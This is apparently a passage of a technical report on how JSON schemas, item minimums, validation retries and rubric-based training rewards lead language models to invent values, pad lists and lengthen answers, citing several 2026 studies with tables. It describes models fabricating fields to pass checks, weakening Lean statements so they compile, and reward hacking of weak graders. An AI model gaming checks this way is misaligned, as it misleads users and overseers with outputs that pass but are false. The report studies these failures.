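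Nguyen and colleagues say that making a second call nearly doubles the number of tokens. They also tested a method in which the model reasons freely until it produces a particular token, and the software then starts enforcing the schema. This added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. Current models that reason before they answer can work in much the same way, provided the software applies the schema only to the final answer.

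The second call can also introduce errors. Tam and colleagues found that converting free text into JSON usually preserved accuracy but slightly lowered it for Llama 3 8B. The risk is probably greater with a long report than with a numeric answer, because the model has to decide which findings to include. Keeping the free-text version lets a reviewer check the JSON against it.

A developer who wants a single call can at least put the fields in a sensible order. The example security review schema near the start of this report lists `severity` before `findings`. If the software follows that order, the model has to rate the flaw before it lists any evidence. Moving `severity` to the end has no drawback and lets the rating depend on the findings.

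## Required fields when there is nothing to report

Moving `severity` to the end doesn't help if there are no findings to base it on. Suppose the security scan crashed before it tested anything. The schema requires a rating of "low", "medium" or "high", so a report that truthfully leaves the rating out fails the check, and the model can pass only by giving a rating without evidence.

A required field causes trouble when none of its permitted values means "unknown". The keyword `required` alone doesn't create this problem, since the schema can still allow null. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 invented something in every form without an "unknown" option, although it almost never did so in prose. Many smaller models invent answers in any format, often even when the schema includes such an option.

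### Asking about replies the model cannot see

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed thirteen models a social media post with its engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Each model then had to describe how people were reacting. The material could not answer that question, so any definite claim about what the replies said was invented.

The post and the question stayed the same, and only the answer format changed:

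- two to four sentences of prose
- a JSON schema with escape values, which were "insufficient_evidence" for closed lists and null for strings and arrays
- a JSON schema with required fields and no escape values, including a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote

Nine of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had 0.8 to 26 billion parameters. The other four were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Each model answered 40 times in each format, except that Opus 4.8 answered 53 times in each JSON format.

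Usman defines two rates:

coerced fabrication rate = share of outputs with an invented value under the required schema  
escape utilization rate = 1 − share of outputs with an invented value under the escape schema

Neither rate counts a refusal as an invention, so a model could have a high escape utilization rate without ever entering an escape value. The table shows the share of outputs that contained an invention.

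| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Haiku refused all 40 times and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused 39 of 53 times.

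A second task used 20 support tickets that included details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it wrote prose or had escape values available, but it invented something on every ticket when it had to fill in required fields. It always chose a sentiment from the closed list, usually "frustrated". It invented complaints on three tickets but never a quote, and wrote "no quote available" in the text field instead.

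The 100% rate therefore hides a large difference between fields. Of the 60 fields on the 20 tickets, 23 (38%) contained an invention, and 20 of those 23 were the sentiment field. When the schema has no value for "nothing to report", a model can still write a true answer in a text field, but it can't choose one from a closed list.

None of the Claude models invented anything about the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet always refused to fill in the required schema, though Sonnet had invented reactions to most of the social media posts. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the models that refused were not refusing forms in general.

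### Whether the format causes the invention

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The best evidence is that GPT-5.5 invented answers 0% of the time when the JSON schema let it report that it had none, and 100% of the time when the schema's required fields gave it no way to do so. Both formats were JSON and a program marked both, so neither JSON alone nor a change in scoring explains the difference. Scoring might partly explain the model's jump from 2% in prose to 100% with required fields, because an automated grader marked the prose.

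The effect is much weaker across the other models. The average fabrication rate for all thirteen was 75% in prose and 85% with required fields. Without GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 84%. Haiku's refusals lower the 84%, but the gap is small mainly because most of the open-weight models were already inventing answers in prose, so the required fields could not raise the rate much.

Other researchers have seen the same behavior without varying the format. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports that the smallest models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, found 93–100% of the values in the documents, but only 15–43% of the values they returned were correct. The researchers attribute the errors to models supplying plausible values for information missing from the documents.

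Some of what Usman counts as invention might also be a reasonable guess. A customer who has called three times about a high-priority problem may well be frustrated. In prose, a model can honestly write that the customer is "possibly frustrated", but a closed list doesn't allow "possibly", so the same guess becomes an assertion. This may explain part of the increase for sentiment, but it doesn't excuse listing themes from unseen replies.

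The samples are small but large enough to support the main finding. With 40 inventions in 40 trials, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's rate runs from 91% to 100%. Opus's rates of 9% and 13% are too close to tell apart. A more serious limitation is that one author built all the items from templates and tested only two kinds of form, so GPT-5.5 might behave differently with another schema. Usman also reached the commercial models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add instructions that users can't see.

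Explicit instructions did not reliably prevent fabrication. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5 or three of the open-weight models. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned a form full of nulls, and Opus continued to avoid fabricating. Usman ran only ten trials per model, but *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) also found that some models let schema instructions override the prompt, while others gave the schema too little weight.

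No one appears to have repeated Usman's experiment. In the closest independent test, *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) asked eight open-weight models to list items such as requests or medications. Of the documents used, 105 had nothing to list.

| Format | Outputs with at least one entry |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.9% |
| Minimum of one entry, shown in the prompt | 42.3% |
| Minimum of one entry, enforced | 82.4% |
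| Minimum of one entry, enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 30.0% |

The figures exclude placeholders such as "N/A". They support the claim that a format produces false entries when it gives a model no way to report that there is nothing to enter, and enforcing the format accounts for most of the increase. But some of the entries could be the wrong kind of text copied from the document, not inventions. Barali and Paudel also tested no closed models, so Usman's work is still the only evidence for GPT-5.5's result.

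### Whether models use an escape value

The obvious remedy is to add an escape value. In the security review, the developer could extend the list of severities and let a field for quoting the scan log be null:

```json
"severity":  {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high",
                       "insufficient evidence"]},
"log_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

Both fields can remain required. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool that questions students about their essays. Its schema requires every field but allows the fields for essay excerpts to be null, so the model doesn't have to tie a question to a passage. The server then drops any excerpt that doesn't match the essay exactly.

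In Usman's main task, GPT-5.5 used the escape values every time, but eight of the nine open-weight models still invented answers at least 92% of the time. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, invented answers in 60% of trials with escape values and 88% in prose, so Usman's claim that all nine ignored the escape values is slightly too strong.

Enforcing the schema did not help. Usman ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding that permitted the escape values. In about 200 trials, the models never used one for sentiment, themes or the quote. They used "insufficient_evidence" 12 times for the level of controversy, after filling in everything else. Usman interprets this as the models avoiding escape values when using one would mean leaving out an answer. But two models produced all 12 cases, and small models may simply be bad at connecting missing evidence with a particular entry in a list.

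Allowing "N/A" worked much better in Barali and Paudel's study, where it cut the share of false lists from 82.4% to 30.0%, below the rate with no minimum. Their models were mostly larger than Usman's, with up to 32 billion parameters, and the prompt told them to use "N/A" if the information was not available.

Performance also depends on the task. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models clinical questions with an "insufficient information" option. When that option was correct, GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, more often than any other model tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented reactions in 58% of Usman's trials with escape values, but it rarely made a similar error in *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026). In that test, it read synthetic emergency notes and marked each finding as present, absent or unknown. It recorded an undocumented finding as absent 0.022 times per case, or roughly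 1% of the undocumented findings.

Vera Zúñiga's format may have helped. The model had to supply an exact quote for every finding it attributed to the note, and a program changed the entry to "unknown" if the note did not contain the quote.

Models can also use an escape value such as "unknown" too often. *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (2026) tested a model on a 134-item form for patients at an Italian emergency department and found that it was cautious and tended to answer "unknown". In Vera Zúñiga's test, a small Qwen model answered "unknown" for 17% of the findings that the notes explicitly ruled out. This is the safer mistake, because someone can still ask about an unknown finding.

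The escape value also needs a clear meaning. For *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two versions of GPT-5.4 fill in 17 fields from hospital discharge summaries, using three wordings of the prompt. Each field could be "yes", "no" or "not_documented". The median agreement between wordings, corrected for chance, was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not_documented". The wording mainly affected whether the models recorded a finding as ruled out or as not mentioned, rather than whether they recorded it as present.

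### When a blank becomes a normal result

Confusing a missing result with a normal one can change a decision. Doctors use the HEART score to estimate risk in patients with chest pain, with 0 to 3 points meaning low risk and 4 to 6 moderate. Suppose a note documents 2 points but omits the result of the troponin blood test, which is worth 0 to 2 points. The true score is between 2 and 4, so the risk could be low or moderate. Software that treats the missing result as normal adds 0 points and reports low risk.

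Vera Zúñiga compared treating missing findings as normal with keeping them as unknown and asking a simulated clinician about any that could change the risk category. In 1,200 cases covering six clinical calculators, asking led to the right category 99.4% of the time, compared with 91.2% when missing findings were treated as normal. Treating them as normal put 8.5% of patients in a category that was too low. That share would probably differ in a real hospital, because information that could change the category was deliberately left out of half the notes.

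Invented values can distort totals as well as individual decisions. Suppose a company receives 1,000 support tickets, 50 of which have no transcript. Among the other 950, 190 customers (20%) are frustrated. If the model also marks the 50 customers without transcripts as frustrated, the dashboard shows 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. Every ticket passes the schema check, and a manager could easily mistake the extra four percentage points for a decline in service.

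### Refusals that count as failures

Refusing to fill in the form avoids the false value but breaks the pipeline, a cost that Usman calls the refusal tax.

A validity check wrongly ranks GPT-5.5 above Haiku here. All 40 of GPT-5.5's forms contained invented answers, and all 40 of Haiku's honest refusals broke the format. When the evidence is missing and a required field has a fixed list of values with no option such as "unknown", no truthful output can pass, so any report that passes contains an unsupported value.

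The check also can't distinguish a refusal from a technical fault. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models to extract data from 35 PDF documents. GPT-5 returned an empty response for 22 of them. The validity rate would have been the same if it had carefully explained in each case why it could not complete the form.

Haiku and Opus could refuse in prose only because Usman showed them the schema without enforcing it. Usman did not test whether they would have invented answers under an enforced schema.

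On the support tickets, Opus refused in a better way, returning JSON of its own design with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This broke the schema, but a program could still read it. A developer could allow such an object in place of the full form, so that the refusal passes the check and goes to a person.

A pipeline can also record whether a value is missing because the source didn't mention it or because the extraction failed. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a pipeline that fills in 53 items from each summary of a sarcoma case. If the summary doesn't mention a number, the pipeline stores "unknown". If an answer fails validation three times, the pipeline leaves the item out and logs the error.

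### Giving credit for a truthful blank

Ferguson and colleagues build this difference into their scoring. Each field in an output has one of three states:

- present, when it contains a value
- null, when the output explicitly marks it as empty
- missing, when the field does not appear at all

The scoring program compares these states with an answer key that people prepared. If the key has a value and the output lacks the field, the error is an omission. If the key has null and the output has a value, the error is a hallucination. If both have null, the model has correctly reported that there was nothing to find.

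A field correctly left blank earns credit only if the whole output is valid. Ferguson and colleagues score an invalid output zero on every field, so a refusal written in prose earns nothing even if every field should have been blank.

A separate benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, comes from Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at a company that sells extraction software. It also gives credit for a correct null, but treats a missing field as null. This rule is simpler, but it gives a model that skipped a blank field the same credit as one that reported it as blank.

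Many scores give no such credit. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their *SO-Bench* measures mainly capture recall, the share of correct values that the model finds. A model that invents many fields can still score well.

Which model looks better can depend on the choice of score. For example, two models might fill in a ten-field form when the source answers only six of the fields. Both get those six right, but one leaves the remaining four blank and the other invents values for them.

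| Score | Four truthful blanks | Four invented values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fields filled in | 60% | 100% |
| Recall of the six real values | 100% | 100% |
| Share of fields correct, including blanks | 100% | 60% |

Even a score based on correct decisions can favour invention if it treats "unknown" as an error. Vera Zúñiga repeated the hospital test with a simulated clinician who sometimes gave wrong answers or none. Treating missing findings as normal was then right 88.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the asking policy. But it placed 8.4% of patients in a category that was too low, compared with 0.3% for the asking policy. Most of the asking policy's lost accuracy came from cases it left open when the clinician couldn't answer, which the score counted as mistakes.

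Giving credit for blanks also creates a loophole. A model that returns null for everything would score 40% on the ten-field form, and 90% on a form where nine fields in ten are blank. Reporting hallucinations and omissions separately exposes this, because such a model hallucinates nothing but omits every value that the source contains.

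## Minimum item counts and retries after a failed check

A minimum count can require false entries even when the source contains something to report. The security review schema requires at least three findings. If the scan found only one flaw, the model can pass the check only by adding two entries that aren't findings.

Besides documents with nothing to list, Barali and Paudel tested many that held some items but fewer than the schema required. In one email, the sender asks what share of the recipient's time will go on certain legal matters. He adds that the accounting group knows the answer will be a guess, and signs off. The prompt told the model to list all the requests, and the schema set `minItems` to 3. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, returned three entries:

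1. the request
2. the sentence about the accounting group
3. "Thanks, Alan"

All three items are real text from the email, and the list fits the schema. Barali and Paudel picked this example because it illustrates the pattern, but they chose others by a fixed rule. One of those was a receipt with a single purchase. When asked for at least three purchased items, the same model added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL".

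### How a minimum changed the lists

Barali and Paudel registered their plan before the main experiment. They took 558 documents from nine annotated sets, including emails, meeting transcripts, job ads and medical case reports. Each document had zero to six true items. Eight open-weight models had to list the items, with the number k set at 1, 3 or 5.

If a document has n true items and the minimum k is greater than n, no truthful entry can fill the remaining k − n places. The main results cover these documents, with minimums of 3 and 5. A list is over-long if it has more than n entries, not counting repeats and placeholders such as "N/A".

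| How the prompt or schema gave the count | Over-long lists | True items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Maximum, shown | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| "Up to k" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Minimum, shown | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum, shown, plus a line saying fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum, enforced | 90.1% | 8.6% |
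| Minimum, enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

The last column covers every document with at least one item and depends on an automatic matcher, so it is less certain than the over-long column.

About a third of lists were too long even when models were shown no count, because models often extract things that nobody asked for. Showing a minimum raised that share by roughly 20 percentage points. To exclude errors that happen without a count, Barali and Paudel also looked only at documents for which a model had returned the right number of entries when shown no count. When they showed a minimum for these documents, 35.2% of the lists became too long.

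Showing the models a minimum item count lengthened lists for six of the eight and added 0.62 entries on average. The exceptions were the two smallest models. One of them often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, which the scoring program counted as an empty list. Without that model, the average increase is 0.80 entries.

The results depend on the researchers' counts of the true items. An AI assistant cleaned the original annotations under rules the researchers set, which changed the count for about a quarter of the documents. The two researchers then each counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the answers. One matched the cleaned count on 35 documents and the other on 38. Showing the minimum raised the share of over-long lists by 20.9 percentage points using the cleaned counts and 19.3 using the original annotators' counts.

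The 90.1% for enforced minimums is less surprising, since the software doesn't let the model close the list early. A model can still fill the spare places with repeats or "N/A". Explicitly allowing "N/A" cut the share of over-long lists to 51.0%, but the two smallest models barely used it and still padded more than 80% of their lists. Ministral 3 14B padded only 24.3% of its lists when "N/A" was available, but it missed 29.4% of the true items, up from 9.9%.

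An enforced minimum can be reasonable when missing an item does much more harm than including a false one. It cut the share of true items missed from 17.0% to 8.6%, but raised the average number of wrong or surplus entries per list from 2.4 to 3.2. A security team that checks every finding anyway might accept the extra entries. The shown minimum added entries without increasing the number of true items found.

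Public schemas rarely require more than one item in a list. Barali and Paudel searched 9,542 of them and found that 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of text strings or objects, but only 0.3% required two or more. A minimum of one is a problem only when a document has nothing to list.

### Ruling out other causes

A shown minimum lengthened lists only for documents with too few true items to meet it. For documents with enough, lists were 0.15 entries shorter with a shown minimum than with no count, and the share of true items missed hardly changed. If the minimum lengthened lists by making the model more thorough, it should have lengthened these too.

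Another possibility is that the model moves its list length toward any number in the schema. Replacing `minItems` with `maxItems` tests this, because the schema then contains the same number but permits a short list. With `maxItems`, 35.7% of lists were too long, close to the 34.5% without a count. Among the documents that a model had counted correctly, 5.0% of lists were too long when the schema showed a maximum, compared with 35.2% when it showed a minimum.

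A maximum item count shortened lists by about half an entry on average, and models missed more true items (20.9%, up from 17.0%).

Barali and Paudel also kept the minimum and added a sentence telling the model to list everything available if the document had fewer than k items. The share of over-long lists fell to 31.0%, slightly below the level with no count, so most of these models can stop short of the minimum when the prompt permits it. But the models also stopped too early more often and missed 24.3% of the true items.

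### Why checking against the source misses this padding

A developer can guard against invented entries by checking that each entry appears in the source, as Vera Zúñiga's program did with quotes from emergency notes. In Barali and Paudel's data, an exact-match check would have caught nearly all the entries classed as invented, since only 0.6% of them appeared word for word in the document.

Most of the padding was real text, however. When the model was shown a minimum, about 63% of the surplus entries were real text of the wrong kind, like the sign-off in the email, and at most 30% were invented. Others were fragments of a true item that the model had split in two. Altogether, 46.6% of the surplus entries passed the source check.

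True entries don't always pass either, because models sometimes reword them or drop a few words. Across all conditions, 80.6% of true entries passed, compared with 46.6% of surplus ones, so a true entry was only about 1.7 times as likely to pass. If half of the entries are true before the check, about 63% of those that pass are true. Under an enforced minimum, 65.6% of surplus entries passed, which lowers the ratio to 1.2 and the share of passing entries that are true to 55%.

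The check only tests whether an entry's text appears in the email. "Thanks, Alan" does appear, so it passes even though it isn't a request. To catch the error, a person or another model would have to compare the entry with what the user asked for.

Extraction without any minimum produces the same kind of error. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) examined what models wrongly extract from reports on cyberattacks. An estimated 65.6% of the false entries were background mentions, names that appear in the report but have no bearing on the attack. Only 1.2% had no support in the report. According to Barali and Paudel, a cap of three items in that study raised the share of correct entries for one type of name from 6.0% to 38.1%. A minimum instead pushes the model towards the background material.

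### Whether a short list is the right answer

The prompt for the email includes instructions to list all the requests and to return at least three, and no truthful list can do both. Barali and Paudel decided in advance that a correct answer follows the first instruction, and gave three reasons. First, the instruction to list all the requests is about this particular email, whereas a developer writes the schema for a whole pipeline before seeing any document. Second, a short list still contains correct data, whereas padding makes the list wrong in a way that no format check catches. Third, if the minimum took priority, any filler would count as correct, even invented requests.

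But the schema is an instruction too, and the minimum is its most precise requirement. The model's input doesn't show whether the developer chose the number carelessly or whether a later program will crash on fewer than three entries. Instruction-following benchmarks also reward models for meeting stated counts. On this view, the problem is the developer's schema, since the model followed it.

Barali and Paudel accept that models pad partly because they are following instructions, and one of their side experiments supports this. When shown a minimum, Qwen3.5-9B made 81–83% of its lists too long with reasoning on, compared with 43–47% with reasoning off. A phrase search found that the reasoning behind 88–89% of its over-long lists mentioned that the document held too few items, but the model padded the lists anyway. Reasoning didn't lengthen Gemma 4 31B's lists, so the result may not apply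 to other models.

The size of the effect doesn't depend on which instruction should take priority, because the main measure is only how much the count changes the length of the list. The second reading explains the model's behaviour better, and on that reading much of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the schema. But this doesn't help the person who receives the list and sees two requests that Alan never made. A model could serve that person and still acknowledge the minimum by returning the one request with a note that the list is short. When a minimum was shown, only 5.6% of outputs contained such a note or a placeholder and no padding.

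Closed models may pad less than the open-weight ones in this study. In Usman's support-ticket test, GPT-5.5 rarely invented complaints, even though the list required a minimum number of them.

### Counts stated in the prompt

A number in the prompt can have this effect without a schema, including on closed models. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. An expert annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. One version of the prompt stated a number that was two below the annotator's count, and another stated one that was two above it.

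When the stated number rose by four, two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, while two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more. The small increase doesn't show that the Gemini models resist such suggestions, because they reported too few errors under every prompt and may tend towards short lists.

GPT-4o provides the clearest case of padding. In a passage with four errors, it found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, it reported the same error and five more, four of them nonexistent spacing mistakes. It still missed the other three real errors.

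A score based on counts would treat this as an improvement. Yang calculates such a score for each passage, which simplifies to

score = 2 × min(R, N) / (R + N)

where R is the number of errors reported and N the true number. With one correct report out of four errors, GPT-4o scores 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4. With that report and five false ones, it scores 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8. Padding doubled the score without finding another error.

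The averages show a similar gap. Across 83 passages, stating the true number of errors raised the count score by 0.22, but raised the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

Understating the number of errors led to fewer reports. On a passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from reporting 11 to reporting two when told there were two. But all six models scored highest for identifying specific errors when the stated number was too low, on a measure that penalises false reports more heavily than missed errors. Yang tested only numbers that were off by two, so a number much further off might have less influence.

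A model writing from memory has no source text to copy. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginnings of lists that were too long to complete truthfully, such as a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The models nearly always gave correct answers first, then invented some, and finally repeated themselves.

Larger models repeated items less often and invented them more often. This makes padding to meet a minimum count harder to detect as models improve, because the keyword `uniqueItems` can reject exact repeats but not invented items.

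Models still invented answers when the prompt left out the number 25. In one family of models, the smaller ones averaged 2.9 invented answers per list and the larger ones 6.2. Nearly all the models trained to follow instructions invented even more when told to give only facts they were sure of and then stop.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Most of the much newer models that Barali and Paudel tested did shorten their lists when told that fewer items were fine. Ivgi and colleagues' finding that a model tends to give its best answers first will probably hold up longer. Because of that order, each increase in a minimum is likely to add worse entries than the previous increase did.

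### Sending a failed report back

When a report fails validation, many pipelines return it to the model with the validator's error message and ask for another attempt. Barali and Paudel did this once for each readable list that fell short of a minimum shown to the model. The table covers the lists from documents that contained fewer items than the minimum.

| Model | Lists sent back | Over-long before | Over-long after |
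|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 639 | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 508 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 419 | 21.5% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 427 | 11.2% | 44.0% |

A second copy of Ministral, run on a cloud service, gave almost the same result. Gemma did best partly because 30% of its second attempts included a placeholder or a note that the list was short.

Most of the short lists were acceptable before the retry. Of the 678 lists that Qwen submitted below the minimum, 639 came from documents with too few items to meet it, and 90% of those 639 were not over-long. The study deliberately included many such documents, so in an ordinary pipeline a larger share of short lists might be incomplete. The validator gives the same message whether the list is incomplete or the document has too few items. After the retry, 73% of Qwen's lists met the minimum.

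Retries would favour padding even if the model ignored the error message. Suppose a document has too few items, and on each attempt the model pads the list with probability q and otherwise returns a truthful short list. The pipeline stops at the first list that passes. With up to r retries, the chance that it ends with a padded list is

1 − (1 − q)^(r + 1)

If q is 20%, a single attempt has a 20% chance of giving a padded list. With three retries, the chance of getting one rises to 59%. In the other 41% of cases, the pipeline runs out of attempts and records a failure, so it never accepts a truthful list.

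Retries look much better in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026). Three small open models each wrote structured records, with diagnosis codes, procedure codes and doses, for 320 invented clinical cases. At first, 89.0% of the 960 records fitted the schema. After up to two retries, each given a list of the faulty fields, 99.0% did.

Nearly all of the first failures involved notation. A model might write "BD", the international abbreviation for twice a day, where the schema required the American "BID", or put "CPT_" in front of a billing code. Correcting the notation doesn't change what the record means, and a billing system would reject the uncorrected record. Failures like these are the strongest case for retries, because a truthful record can pass the check.

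Shen measured only compliance and states that the study did not evaluate whether the records were clinically correct. The validator checks that a diagnosis code has the right pattern, but not that the code exists or suits the patient.

Some of the schema's rules could make a record worse. Two safety flags, for allergy checks and drug interaction screening, must be true. If nobody has checked for allergies and the model truthfully reports this, the record fails and the retry prompts the model to correct the flag. Another rule limits doses to five simple units. One record failed every retry because its dose was in mg/kg/hour, which isn't one of them. If the model had shortened the unit to "mg", the record would have passed with a different dose. Failing was safer, since under Shen's proposal a person would review any record the retries can't fix.

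The error message also affects how much a retry helps. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends telling the model where the failure occurred, what the validator found and what it expected. Additional attempts helped more when they came with new information. But feedback can't help with a fault that the validator doesn't detect. When a list is too short, the message only repeats the minimum, which the model has already seen, and adds no information about the document.

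Error messages can also leave out part of the problem. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, examined 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in a pipeline that allowed up to three retries per step. The most common failure was JSON that looked correct but was wrapped in code-block markers. When Verma removed the markers, only 48.0% of these outputs were valid. Most of the others contained text over a maximum length, which the original error had not mentioned. A model that fixed only the reported fault would then fail the length check. Verma did not check whether the contents were correct.

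A retry loop can also change the meaning of output that isn't a list. *Sage* (2026) translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. When the only feedback comes from the Lean compiler, the model often gets a statement to compile by deleting its conditions or making them trivial, which produces a valid statement of a different theorem. *Sage* therefore adds a second grader that compares the translation's meaning with the original, and the model has to satisfy both the compiler and the grader.

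A pipeline could treat a short list differently from malformed JSON by asking the model to look again for missed items and return the same list if it finds none. Barali and Paudel did not test such a message. With a similar line in the first prompt, Kimi K3 and three other large models still gave 0.3 to 0.5 more entries per list than they did without a minimum count. Barali and Paudel's simplest recommendation is to leave `minItems` off any list whose length depends on the document.

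## What happens when length and format count toward the training reward

If developers reward a model during training for passing a length or format check, the model learns to write to meet that check, even in reports that nobody checks. Using the same check to trigger a retry changes only the report being retried.

In several experiments, answers grew longer as automated scores rose. In the most detailed of these, graders that did not see the scoring criteria preferred the model from before training. But rewarding form doesn't always produce padding, and much depends on whether extra text keeps raising the score.

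### From one score to a habit

Reinforcement learning turns a score into a change in the model by repeating three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program or an automated grader scores each answer.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that answers above the group's average score become more likely and answers below it less likely.

A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), sets the direction and size of each adjustment with

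Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

where Rᵢ is the score of answer i. Suppose a model writes four security reviews. Three short ones score 0.50 and a padded one scores 0.70. The padded review gets an A of 1.73, and each short one gets −0.58.

If the padded review had scored only 0.51, these values would be the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. A grader that scores longer answers slightly higher can therefore push a model strongly towards longer answers when the answers are otherwise equally good.

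A pass-or-fail check stops having any effect once every answer passes. If all four reviews reach an 800-word minimum, the check gives them the same score. Training on it should push the model up to 800 words but not on to 2,000. A grader that gives a little more credit for every extra page keeps rewarding longer answers.

### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

Length can count toward the reward even if nobody scores it directly. Developers often train models with rubrics, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

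R = (Σ wₖgₖ over positive criteria + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative criteria) / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A positive criterion describes something the answer should have, and a negative criterion describes a fault. An answer earns credit for each positive criterion it meets and each fault it avoids.

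In a hypothetical rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, nine are met by including specific content, such as the name of the affected software, and the tenth is met by making no false claims. A short, accurate answer meets four of the nine and the tenth, so it scores (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.5. A padded answer meets seven of the nine but contains a false claim, so it scores 7 / 10 = 0.7. Training on these scores would make answers like the padded one more likely.

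The developer could reverse the order only by giving the criterion about false claims more than three times the weight of any other. Even then, a second false claim would not lower the score further, because the grader records only whether the answer contains any.

### An experiment with medical and science questions

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this effect in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. The model received only the question and wrote 16 answers, which a grader scored against the rubric.

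In each subject, they trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored answers during and after training but did not affect the reward. On answers from the original model, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

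This design separates two ways training can go wrong. The grader can give credit that the rubric doesn't justify, or it can correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured grader error every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

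| Training grader | Subject | New credits that the panel rejected | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21% throughout | 2.8 times |
| | Science | 19% to 28% throughout | 1.6 times |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after real progress had stopped. In medicine, the reward calculated from the panel's judgements rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. False credits grew about as much in the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as in the 7-billion-parameter one.

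Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by explaining fewer items than required. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, the grader accepted something too loosely related, most often because the answer merely touched on the right topic, which filler can easily do.

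The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the stronger one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same, so a better grader reduces the problem without eliminating any type of mistake.

### When the grader applies the rubric correctly

A more accurate grader doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the original model's answers on 500 questions. The same panel of models judged the answers with and without the rubric, so differences in grader capability can't explain a difference between the two results.

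With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain why:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
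| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

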